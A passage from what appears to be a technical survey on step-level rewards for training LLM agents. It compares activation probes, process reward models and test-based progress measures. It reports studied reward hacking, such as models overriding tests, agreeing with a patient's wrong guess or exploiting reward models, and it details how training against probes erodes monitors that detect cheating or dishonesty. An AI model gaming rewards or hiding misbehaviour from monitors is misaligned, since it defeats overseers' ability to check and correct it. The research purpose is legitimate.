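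Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train the scorer alongside the agent. Their method, iStar, pairs better and worse runs of the same task. A second language model learns to make the actions in the better runs more likely and those in the worse runs less likely, compared with the agent's previous version. The reward for an action is

r = β · log(scorer's probability / previous agent's probability)

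where β is a scaling factor. If the previous agent gave an action a probability of 0.2 and the scorer gives it 0.3, the reward is about +0.41β. If the scorer gives it 0.1, the reward is −0.69β. The labels only say which run was better, so the scorer can learn which actions mattered only from patterns across many pairs.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WebShop, iStar reached a success rate of 86.5%, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm (RLOO) trained on outcomes alone. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which many mistakes are irreversible, a vision-language model reached 91.7% with iStar and 86.3% without. Both comparisons use three seeds and each run's best validation score. On WebShop, iStar matched RLOO's score after 105 updates, about half as many as RLOO needed, but this count excludes the computation for the second model. On a test of social skills, the gains were 0.14 and 0.48 points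 on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%, which the headline results mistakenly give as 14% and 48%.

Liu and colleagues also tested ways to combine step rewards with outcome rewards, with one training run for each. Normalising the two separately gave 89.1% success on WebShop, while adding them together before normalising gave 81.3%. Developers who use a success probe for step rewards also have to choose how to combine them with outcome rewards.

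### Scores from models that already exist

Developers can avoid training a scorer by having an existing language model judge each step. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads the agent's action and the environment's next response, such as an error message or a test result. It votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the step's reward is the run's outcome plus the average vote. In a failed run with an outcome of 0, a step with votes of +1, +1 and 0 would get a reward of 0.67. The software then compares this reward with the rewards for steps at the same position in other runs.

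After 250 updates, an agent that solves maths problems with tools scored 0.25 with the combined reward and 0.19 with the outcome alone. For an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, the corresponding scores after 120 updates were 0.33 and 0.31. These gains are weak evidence because the maths test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, the computer tasks came from the training set, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. They also note that the judge needs additional hardware.

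Oh and colleagues found a way to get step scores from earlier training. Reinforcement learning often penalises a model for moving away from a reference copy, with a weight β. The best policy under this objective is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(A*(s, a) / β)

where A* is the advantage of action a under that objective. Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = β · log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. If the reference model gives an action a probability of 5% and the trained model gives it 20%, the score is β · log 4, or about 1.39β. The formula also holds when the environment responds unpredictably. It assumes that training reached the optimum, which they acknowledge they can hardly check for public models.

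Using the score to choose one of eight runs on each task raised average success over four benchmarks from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. The best of three general-purpose reward models reached 33.6% and 54.9%. The progress advantage also beat a process reward model trained for the task in question. But the choice of reference matters. In a controlled experiment on Sokoban, using the true reference always led to a successful run, while using a related base model as the reference improved on random choice by only 4.1 points.

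Oh and colleagues did not use the score to train an agent, and their formula suggests a limit on what such training could achieve. Suppose the progress advantage is the only reward, and training applies the same penalty for moving away from the same reference. The net reward for an action is then

β · log(π* / π_ref) − β · log(π / π_ref) = β · log(π* / π)

where π is the agent in training. On average, this is never above zero, and it reaches zero when π equals π*. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the model that supplied the scores. The method could still help to train a different model, or speed up learning alongside an outcome reward, but it adds no information about success that the earlier training lacked.

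### Measuring progress without a learned scorer

Some tasks come with tests that can measure progress directly. *ProCredit* uses AppWorld, where agents carry out requests across simulated apps and tests determine whether they succeeded. After every turn, the software reruns the tests and records the fraction passed, Φ. For example, a request to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others has three tests. An agent that moves the alarm but switches off only one of the others ends with Φ = 2/3 and an outcome of 0.

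ProCredit gives turn t the outcome R plus half of the progress still to come:

G_t = R + 0.5 · (Φ_final − Φ_(t−1))

In the failed alarm run, moving the alarm receives 0.33, switching off the next one 0.17, and declaring the task complete 0. The method adds this credit, minus its average over all turns, to the usual advantage for the whole run. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld's ordinary test set, averaged over three training runs:

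| Training reward | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Outcome, best of four methods | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Outcome plus final progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

The lead over the best outcome-only method shrank from 4.1 points to 0.2 as the models got larger. Larger models produce fewer failed runs for the progress measure to distinguish. On a harder test set that includes unfamiliar apps, the lead was 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points.

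*ProCredit* attributes the gain to crediting progress at the turn where it occurs, but the advantage over simply adding final progress probably comes from less noise. Φ_(t−1) is already fixed when turn t begins, so subtracting it works as a baseline. On average, the turn-level credit favours the same actions as a single reward of R + 0.5 · Φ_final for the whole run. This suggests that a forecast which changes during a run can be useful even as a baseline.

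In the same experiments, discounting future rewards by 5% per turn lowered ProCredit's scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points at the three model sizes, because it favoured short runs and the agents skipped steps that harder tasks required. Developers of forecast-based rewards should probably avoid discounting for the same reason.

Many tasks have too few checks for this method. If a bug fix has a single test that passes only after the last edit, Φ stays at zero until then and every turn receives the same credit. Zhu and colleagues' method, GraphHCA, needs only the final result of each run. It merges identical states from eight runs of a task into one graph and estimates the chance of success in each state by averaging over the actions the runs took there. The reward for an action is the change in the logarithm of this estimate.

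Suppose four runs reach the same room. Two open the fridge, and both succeed. The other two open a drawer, and one succeeds. Ignoring a small discount for longer paths, the chance of success is 0.75 in the room, 1 after opening the fridge and 0.5 after opening the drawer. Opening the fridge therefore earns a reward of log(1/0.75) = +0.29, and opening the drawer earns log(0.5/0.75) = −0.41. If other runs reach the same drawer by a different route, their results also count toward its chance of success.

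With equal numbers of runs and updates, GraphHCA solved 95.7% of ALFWorld tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.1% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 96.9% and 73.4%. GraphHCA reached GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the updates. Its method differs from the core version of the proposal mainly in the source of the forecast and the logarithm. These results are good evidence that rewarding local changes in the chance of success works when the estimates are reliable.

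The method depends on states that recur and on actions with predictable effects. Software repair fits the first condition poorly. If the state is only the code, it stays the same while the agent reads files, so the estimate doesn't reflect what the agent learns from them. If the state includes what the agent has read, two runs will rarely share a state. A success probe doesn't need exact matches because it can generalise from similar activations.

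### How activation probes compare

The table compares a success probe with these methods. "Independent" means that training the agent cannot change the scorer's internal computations.

| Method | Labels needed | Size of scorer | Extra computation per step | Dependence on agent's beliefs | When the agent changes | Independent of the trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probe | Outcomes of runs | A few thousand weights | Almost none, or a reading pass with a frozen reader | Strong | Needs refitting | Only with a frozen reader |
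| AgentPRM | Outcomes of many runs | 3 billion parameters | One reading pass | Weak | Needs retraining | Yes |
| iStar | Pairs of better and worse runs | A second language model | One reading pass, plus training | Partial, since it compares its probabilities with the agent's | Trains continually | Partly |
| OpenClaw-RL | None for the judge | 4 to 8 billion parameters | Several votes | Weak, unless judge and agent share an origin | Judge stays the same | Yes |
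| Progress advantage | None beyond earlier training | Two existing models | One or two reading passes | Strong | Scores reflect the older model | Only with frozen copies |
| ProCredit | Checks that work mid-run | No model | Rerunning the checks | None | Still accurate | Yes |
| GraphHCA | Outcomes of runs | No model | Very little | None | Recalculated from new runs | Yes |

A learned process reward model adds only a small share to the computation of training, even though it can have several billion weights and reading the agent's internal forecast takes only a few thousand. Zhu and colleagues measured about 223 seconds per update, of which collecting runs took 184 and adjusting the model took 25. Adjusting a model takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as having it read the same text, so a scorer of the agent's size might add about 8 seconds, or 4%, to each update. This rough estimate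 leaves out the time to train the scorer and the memory to store it.

A probe that uses a frozen reader saves little running time compared with a process reward model of the same size, because both need a separate reading pass. A linear probe is still quick and simple to fit. Reading from the copy in training avoids that pass but loses the frozen reader's protection. Judges that write out their reasoning are slower than any of these.

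### Information that the agent lacks

A success probe may reproduce the agent's mistakes. For example, if an agent misreads an error message and edits the wrong file, the probe may score that edit as progress. Fitting the probe on real outcomes can help if runs with this kind of edit usually fail, but it cannot give the probe information that the agent never represented.

A separate scorer can reinterpret the error message and represent it correctly. It can also learn from other agents' runs, or receive information that the agent doesn't have, such as the result of an action or hidden tests. The source of the information may matter more than the scorer's size. In Wang and colleagues' work on personal assistants, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one hardly changed the results.

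A scorer with its own weights can still make the same mistakes as the agent. In the experiment with graphical interfaces, the agent and the judge came from the same model, Qwen3VL-8B-Thinking. The judge could see the result of each action, but may well have shared many of the agent's misconceptions. Scorers can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. In the selection tests by Oh and colleagues, ThinkPRM-7B, a process reward model trained on reasoning problems, chose runs that succeeded slightly less often than randomly chosen ones.

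Rule-based checks avoid shared beliefs altogether. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that checks properties such as whether an equation holds or a cited passage appears in a source, without access to the agent's weights or hidden states. With Qwen3.5-4B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the verifier raised accuracy from 57.7% with GRPO to 60.2%. However, a step can pass such a check without bringing the agent closer to an answer.

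*ProCredit* argues that progress rewards must come from the environment and not from the policy's own predictions, citing the collapse in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The collapse is a good reason for caution, but the conclusion is too general because the reward in that experiment did not measure success. FACTOR's step credits also came from the agent's own activations, and they improved training.

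### Process reward models under training pressure

An agent can exploit a separate reward model through the text it writes. Choudhury observed this in an AgentPRM experiment whose reward model was trained on 10,000 runs. After about 400 updates, the agent's success rate started to drop, falling from 82% to 70%, while its process reward kept rising.

Measuring actual success revealed the problem, but comparing several reward models trained on different parts of the data did not, because all their scores rose. Retraining the reward model on the latest agent's runs allowed further improvement, which is why AgentPRM works in rounds. *iStar* trains continually for the same reason. Developers could refit a success probe with much less compute than they would need to retrain a reward model.

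The failure can be much worse without an outcome reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition maths problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9, but accuracy stayed below 4%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style.

The trained model exploited each scorer differently. It produced elaborate but faulty reasoning when scored by a Skywork model, which estimates the chance of success. With a Qwen model, which looks for the first error, it gave answers so short that they contained almost nothing to get wrong. Before training, rewording a solution had usually changed either scorer's output by less than 0.1, so a simple test for sensitivity to style would not have predicted these exploits. The problems were probably also too hard for the small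 model being trained, which left it few ways to earn reward by solving them correctly.

Accuracy on stored examples is also a poor guide to how well larger scorers work in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before giving a score did better than direct scorers in validation, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when the reasoning models were used to train a policy. It also reports that retraining reward models slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

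One defence is to make step rewards conditional on a result that the agent cannot easily fake. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a code generation method that executes the code to decide whether to give the process reward. The same approach could work with a success probe, but it would stop rewarding useful steps in failed runs, and rewarding those steps is one of the main reasons to use step rewards.

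These failures resemble the collapse in the Countdown experiment. It is unclear whether a large scorer is harder to exploit than a linear probe, because no experiment has applied the same training pressure to both.

### The missing comparison

Kim and colleagues come closest to this comparison with PAIR, but they tested it against an untrained language model judge rather than a trained process reward model. The POISE paper compares its method with a full-size critic, but as a source of baselines rather than rewards. Neither result shows whether a success probe or a process reward model gives better step rewards.

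A direct experiment would train copies of the same agent on long tasks, with five different sources of step rewards:

- no step rewards, only the outcome;
- a success probe on the activations of the copy in training;
- the same kind of probe on a frozen reader;
- a process reward model that starts from the same model as the frozen reader, with all its weights trained;
- the frozen reader's rewards, shuffled among the steps of each run.

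The two probes and the process reward model should learn to predict final success from the same labelled runs. Each version should use the same credit formula, keep the outcome reward, and refit its scorer equally often. Comparing the two probes would show whether using the agent's current activations helps or hurts. Comparing the frozen-reader probe with the process reward model would show what training a whole scorer adds over a linear readout. The shuffled rewards would show whether it matters which step gets the credit.

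AppWorld would suit this comparison because its tasks can take dozens of steps and its checks measure progress independently. Software repair should be the second environment, since its tests often give little information about progress until the end. In both, researchers should check a sample of each scorer's step rewards against changes in the success rate, measured by running repeated continuations.

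The main comparison should give every version the same number of runs and environment steps, including those used for labels. A second should give them equal GPU-hours, so that the time saved by scorers that need less compute can go toward collecting more runs. If the standard deviation of success rates across seeds is 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability takes about ten training runs per version, while PAIR's experiments used three.

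The final test should be run after a number of updates fixed in advance and should measure success with checks that no scorer has used. Chen and colleagues warn that the step signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about progress, so an agent that had learned to look successful could score well on both. During training, researchers should also plot each scorer's forecasts against actual success, and continue well after success stops rising, because AgentPRM's decline began only after about 400 updates.

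## Measurements of how training on a probe changes representations

A probe's score can rise while the agent gets no better at its tasks. This can happen because the agent writes different text that the probe scores incorrectly, or because training changes how the model represents the same text, and experiments have found both. Representations changed even under an ordinary reward penalty, though in most tests a newly fitted probe could still recover the information. Nearly all of this evidence concerns detectors of bad behaviour in single responses. Nobody seems to have measured what happens to a success forecast when training rewards an agent for raising it.

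### Separating changes in text from changes in representation

Suppose a probe gives an agent's failed runs an average forecast of 0.30 before training and 0.80 afterwards. To find out why, researchers can keep a copy of the original model, let both models read both sets of failed runs, and apply the same probe each time. The results might look like this:

| Failed runs written by | Read by the original model | Read by the trained model |
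|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Trained agent | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The new runs score 0.60 with the original model's activations, so 0.30 of the rise comes from the text. The other 0.20 is representation drift, because only the model reading the text has changed. The size of the drift can vary with the text, and on the original agent's runs it is 0.15. With a frozen reader, which Prasad and colleagues used for their rewards, the reward depends only on the left column, so drift cannot raise it.

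### Why the pressure on activations is indirect

In theory, reinforcement learning should put less pressure on representations than training that passes gradients through the probe. Let π_θ(x) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes text x, and let R_θ(x) be the probe's score when the same model reads x. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ_x π_θ(x) · R_θ(x)

A change in the weights can affect both factors, so the gradient has two terms:

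∇J = Σ_x R_θ(x) · ∇π_θ(x) + Σ_x π_θ(x) · ∇R_θ(x)

The first term makes high-scoring text more likely, while the second changes the activations so that the same text scores higher. Policy gradient methods such as GRPO and PPO compute only the first term. They treat the score as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through the probe. If a developer adds the score to the loss function and differentiates it, the update also includes the second term.

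Representations still change when the second term is left out, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. Making some text more likely also changes the activations, and some of these changes may raise the score. But the responses in a batch normally come from the same weights and can differ only in their text, so the reward does not directly favor one representation of a text over another. We should therefore expect the text to change first and any drift in the representations to come later.

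### Drift under ordinary reward penalties

Wong and colleagues observed this order in Qwen3-4B. They built three environments in which the model could earn reward improperly, by overriding the tests in coding problems, agreeing with a patient's wrong guess in medical chat, or inventing details in biographies. The model answered each prompt in a single response. They trained every variant with ten seeds, and each coding run had 400 updates of 256 responses.

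In the main coding experiment, an attention probe read the activations of the copy in training. If it flagged a response as cheating, the response lost 3 points, as much as correct code could earn. Most runs learned to cheat anyway. The probe first began to miss cheating that it would also have missed on the original model's activations, and drift followed once cheating was common. The table shows the average drift on the probe's scale from 0 to 1, where a negative value means that the trained model's activations made the same text look more innocent:

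| Use of the probe in the coding environment | Average drift |
|---|---|
| Penalty, probe fitted on other kinds of data | −0.24 |
| Penalty, probe fitted on this task, new seeds | −0.32 |
| Penalty, probe fitted on this task, repeated seeds | 0.00 |
| Flagged responses dropped from training | None |

A penalty can therefore cause drift even if it enters training only as a number. Wong and colleagues note that this is contrary to earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues. The drift was largely local. It was strong at layer 22, where the probe read, weaker at layer 18, and absent at layer 9, while the scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. A held-out probe at a distant layer might therefore have kept working, at least on text it could already judge correctly.

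Dropping flagged responses was the simplest design that prevented drift. A dropped response earns neither a reward nor a penalty and does not count toward the group's average. Some models trained this way still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed, but their representations did not drift, so reinforcement learning and cheating alone cannot explain the drift in the penalised runs. This is the best evidence that the penalty caused the drift.

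However, the method did not solve the cheating problem. Even when the software used perfect labels to decide which responses to drop, four of ten runs learned to override the tests. The labels counted a response as cheating only if the override succeeded and the code was wrong. Failed override attempts, and correct solutions that also contained an override, stayed in training and kept reinforcing the behavior.

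Repeating the seeds also prevented drift, but this has little practical use. Wong and colleagues fitted that probe on responses from three earlier training runs, then repeated those runs with the probe switched on. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems, the drift was as large as with the less accurate probe. It isn't clear why the order should matter so much, and three runs are too few to rely on.

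Wong and colleagues found that runs with a larger penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 updates were less likely to cheat (a correlation of −0.65) but drifted somewhat more (a weak correlation of −0.24). In the strongest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Drift averaged −0.62 in the collapsed runs with probes.

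In one run, drift appeared without any cheating. The probe's threshold was so low that it wrongly flagged about 60% of responses at the start. By the end of training it flagged almost none, and drift had reached about −0.2. The probe had become more accurate on these honest responses, but it had also become worse at detecting cheating. When the trained model read stored examples of cheating, the probe detected only 48% of them, down from 89% before training. The developers could not have noticed this loss from the model's answers.

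### Why accuracy before training predicts so little

Before training, the probe fitted on the coding task itself had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.84 for the probe fitted on other data, but it drifted at least as much on new seeds. In the biography environment, a probe that had detected 68% of invented biographies in advance detected only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

Simulated detectors with random errors help to explain this. Cheating in the coding environment scores 3.5 points, 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for valid code. If a detector is right 90% of the time, the average penalty for cheating is 2.7, which leaves an average score of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it scores 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 on average. False alarms reduce this by 0.3, to 1.25. Honest attempts therefore score higher, and the model cannot change this by favouring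 one kind of response, as it can when a detector's errors follow a pattern. At 70% accuracy, cheating scores 1.4 and honesty 0.65, so random errors can still make cheating the better strategy, but even these detectors did at least as well as the real ones.

A detector kept out of training can still make the same errors as the one used in training. Wong and colleagues also used language models as judges, and over three training runs, the accuracy of the judge that set the penalty fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same responses. Held-out probes could likewise make the same errors as the training probe when the text changes, even if representations drift only at the training probe's layer.

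### Held-out and newly fitted probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested directly whether held-out probes keep working. They fitted linear probes to detect toxic replies by Gemma-3-1B and trained the model in two ways. In preference training, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. The model then learned to prefer the former. In the other method, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while its loss function included the probe's score, so gradients did flow through the probe. The original model gave toxic replies to 22–23% of test comments. The last three columns show AUROC after training:

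| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
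| Imitation, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Held-out probes remained accurate in every version that used probes, and ten probes were not consistently better than one. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favors preserving the features that the probe detects. A simpler explanation for why that probe kept working is that it scored the replies once, before training, using the original model's activations, so later changes in activations could not affect the scores. The larger drop after training with a text classifier may be noise. Each result comes from one seed, and if the AUROC figures are based on the same 100 replies as the toxicity rates, only 11 to 15 were toxic. A figure such as 0.938 would then have a standard error of about 0.05.

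The imitation results are also a mild test, since the probes reduced toxic replies by only three percentage points. Wehner and Fritz believe training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies together, which leaves AUROC almost unchanged. Such a shift would make the probabilities wrong, and a success forecast used as a reward depends on the probabilities as well as their order.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applied much more pressure by using the probe's score as the main training signal and backpropagating through the probe. When a probe with fixed weights was applied to the model as it changed, the loss fell to zero but the model remained harmful. Refitting the probe after every update worked much better. Harmful answers became less common, although many were replaced by garbled text. In a separate experiment, a measure of honesty rose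 from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

New linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty from the representations of models trained with refitted probes. Their AUROC was 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88–0.89 before training, and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before training. These tests used labelled examples like those used to fit the original probes, not text the trained models had written. The results are therefore good evidence that the models still represented the difference between honest and dishonest text, but weaker evidence that a probe would detect dishonesty in a trained model's own answers.

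### Lost accuracy without any probe in the reward

Ordinary agent training can also make probes unreliable. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, fitted several estimators to predict whether Qwen2.5-3B's answers to factual questions were right. They then applied the same estimators to a version of the model that reinforcement learning had trained to use a search tool, with no probe contributing to the reward. This is the closest study to success forecasts in long tasks, because the model takes several steps and the label is whether its final answer is correct. But the estimators judge a finished run and do not forecast the result part-way through.

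The estimators that relied most on internal signals lost the most accuracy. MICE compares the model's intermediate predictions with its final ones, using logistic regression or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). CCPS measures how the hidden states respond to small disturbances.

| Estimator | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Loss recovered by restoring the original text |
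|---|---|---|---|
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.741 | 0.567 | 45% |
| MICE, random forest | 0.773 | 0.559 | 52% |
| CCPS | 0.745 | 0.491 | 11% |

The last column comes from a controlled test in which Ren and colleagues selected questions where both versions of the model gave the same answer using the same search results. Some of the loss in accuracy remained. They then replaced the trained model's reasoning with the original model's, which recovered between 11% and 52% of the remaining loss. They attribute that share to changes in the text.

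Presumably the trained model still processed the text, because the original model processing its own text would have recovered all of the loss. If so, about half of the remaining loss for MICE and most of it for CCPS came from changes in how the model processed identical text. Training on outcomes alone can therefore cause both kinds of mismatch. An experiment that finds drift after rewarding a success forecast needs a comparison agent trained without that reward, to separate drift caused by the reward from drift that would have happened anyway.

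Some signals held up better through training. When Ren and colleagues had the model give its short answer five times from the same point, agreement among the answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8, both before and after training. The sampling increased token use by only 0.8%. A developer could use this kind of check to detect that a probe has become unreliable, at least on tasks with short answers.

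### What carries over to success forecasts

The detectors in these studies mostly lower the reward when they find something bad, whereas a success forecast raises it when the run seems likely to succeed. The forecast also affects the reward at every step, while a cheating detector with a sensible threshold doesn't change the reward for most honest responses. Dropping flagged responses worked for Wong and colleagues, but it has no obvious equivalent for step rewards. Developers could use forecasts to choose which runs to train on, but that would not show which steps in a run deserve credit.

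A cheating probe's score on a given response should not change during training, because whether the response cheats is a fixed fact about its text. A success forecast concerns what the agent will do next, so an accurate one should rise on identical text as the agent improves at its tasks. Only drift beyond the real change in the success rate is an error in the forecast.

If training on the probe damages any signal, it will most likely be the agent's honest signal of doubt or failure. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and then realises that the fix covers only one of two cases. Its forecast of success should fall at that step. If each step is rewarded only for its own change in the forecast, training would penalise the step where the agent noticed the problem. Over many updates, the agent might notice such problems less often, or it might still notice them but no longer represent them in a way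 the probe can detect. In either case, developers would lose a warning they could use to stop a run or have a person check the result.

The outcome reward discourages agents from losing their doubts, because agents that notice their mistakes should succeed more often. Crediting each step with all later changes in the forecast would remove the incentive to lose them, so the risk is greatest when credit is most local. No experiment has shown that agents lose their doubts in this way. But training can weaken a warning signal while the model's behaviour looks fine, as in the run where the cheating probe's detection rate fell from 89% to 48%.

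Probes matter most here because often nothing simpler can replace them. If a response's text plainly shows cheating, a short program may detect it as well as a probe does. But there is no such check for an unfinished repair, and an agent may not write down its doubts.

### The missing measurement

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is a partial example of the measurement that success forecasts need. It trained Qwen3-1.7B on rewards from a separate judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and recorded the true result for all 25,600 answers in each training run. The judge's probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge, and the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. Because the judge had its own weights, the experiment tests how well the judge handled changes in the text, but not representation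 drift.

For success forecasts, researchers could add the measurement to the experiment proposed above for comparing probes with process reward models, which already includes an agent trained only on outcomes. The extra work would be as follows:

1. Before training, fit a second success probe on other tasks and at another layer, and fit honesty probes on statements whose truth is known. Keep all of these out of training.
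2. At fixed intervals, collect several runs of each test task from the current agent, and have both the original and the current model read them.
3. Check calibration at early and late steps, both across tasks and among runs of the same task.
4. Measure drift separately for successful and failed runs, because opposite changes could cancel in an average. At a sample of steps, let the original and trained agents each continue the run many times, and subtract the real change in the success rate from the drift.
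5. Test the honesty probes on the agent's reports about its own work, such as a claim that all tests pass, which software can verify. Then fit new honesty probes to the same reports.

If the held-out honesty probes fail on the reports but newly trained probes succeed, the information is still there in a different form, and refitting the probes can restore the check. If both fail, the information may be gone or too hard for a simple probe to detect. A similar decline in the agent trained only on outcomes would suggest that agent training in general is the cause, as in the results of Ren and colleagues.

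Researchers would need about 250 false reports from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75% in the share that an honesty probe recognises. They would need more reports if many came from the same tasks. They would also need several training runs per version, because drift can differ greatly between seeds.

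## Arguments over training on model internals

Some AI safety researchers think developers should not train on internal signals, even where it works. They worry that developers would lose a potential way to find out that a model is deceiving people or planning something it doesn't write down. A model trained on one probe's score may learn to evade that probe, and perhaps others. The debate is mostly about detectors of deception and cheating, but the objection applies to any reward computed from activations, including a success forecast.

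Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known statements of the objection. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations mean. In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's output, and not on what they find by examining how the model produced it, because they need that examination to find out whether the model is misbehaving. He called training on such findings "the most forbidden technique".

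The objection depends on four premises, and evidence could count for or against each of them:

| Premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal signals give developers a useful check on a model | Early results support it |
| Training on a signal teaches the model to hide what the signal detects | Mixed for detectors of bad behaviour; untested for success forecasts in long agent tasks |
| The damage reaches signals kept out of training | A few small tests on detectors; untested for success forecasts |
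| AI companies will use the technique if it improves performance, without first checking for damage | A prediction, so far untested |

### Whether the check is worth protecting

Nanda (2026) questioned the first premise in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-authored Wong and colleagues' study of cheating detectors. As of February 2026, he did not trust any existing lie detector. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention uses of interpretability in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and Nanda considered those uses "experimental and non-load-bearing".

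The premise has become stronger since then. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that caught reward hacking that language models missed when monitoring the agents' written reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic now runs interpretability-based monitors in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a check that doesn't rely on text is more useful than it was.

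These monitors look for misbehaviour, while a success forecast estimates whether the agent will complete its task. The forecast might help a person notice that a run is going wrong, but probes on coding agents could hardly rank early attempts at the same task. Developers would therefore not lose much if training made only the forecast unreliable, but they would lose more if it also made the monitors unreliable.

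### Whether training hides what a signal measures

Nanda responds to the second premise by arguing that all training optimizes for some imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers accept this for a model's behaviour, avoid it for the model's written reasoning and seldom consider it for activations. Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat behaviour and activations differently.

A critic in the discussion below the post did give a reason. If developers train on behaviour, they can still look for its causes in the model's written reasoning, and then in its activations. If they train on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing deeper to check, so they can't tell whether it is gone or hidden. This is a good answer, provided that training on one internal signal makes the others unreliable, which is the third premise.

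Nanda's other reply is that the probe has to be extremely robust if fooling it is the only way to earn the reward, but if the model can also earn the reward honestly, fooling the probe only has to be harder to learn than the honest route. Nanda reports that this seemed to work to some extent in earlier experiments that removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training. For a success forecast, the honest route is to do the task, so the danger that the model learns to fool the probe should grow with the difficulty of the task. The contrast between RLFR and the Countdown puzzles fits this account, though neither experiment tested it.

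Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but not about every learning system. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even one who is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. In Byrnes's simplified picture, the brain learns beliefs by predicting what will happen, and rewards train a separate system that scores those beliefs as good or bad. Reward doesn't directly change the beliefs, so it creates no direct pressure to make them unreadable, whereas a language model uses the same weights to learn beliefs and to score them.

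Byrnes later added the qualification that separating the two systems removes the pressure to invent deceptive plans that escape detection, but not the pressure to repeat them. If a system already has two deceptive plans and a detector catches only one, reward will make the other more common once the system happens to try it. A plan that partly escapes detection can also lead by small steps to one that fully does.

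The premise applies in full when a success forecast is used as a reward and comes from the copy of the model being trained. If the forecast comes from a frozen copy, the premise applies only to the agent's text. It doesn't apply when the forecast is used as a properly constructed baseline with full returns.

The frozen copy resembles Byrnes's separation, because reward never updates the network that supplies the reading. But in Byrnes's version, the brain's reward system responds to the person's own current beliefs, whereas the frozen copy forms separate beliefs from the agent's text. If the agent has detected a problem but not written it down, the frozen copy may fail to register it.

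### Whether the damage spreads

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasting, has stated a condition that many on both sides could accept. Developers may train on one measure of good behaviour as long as they keep another for validation and don't train on anything remotely similar to it. This condition doesn't specifically prohibit training on activations.

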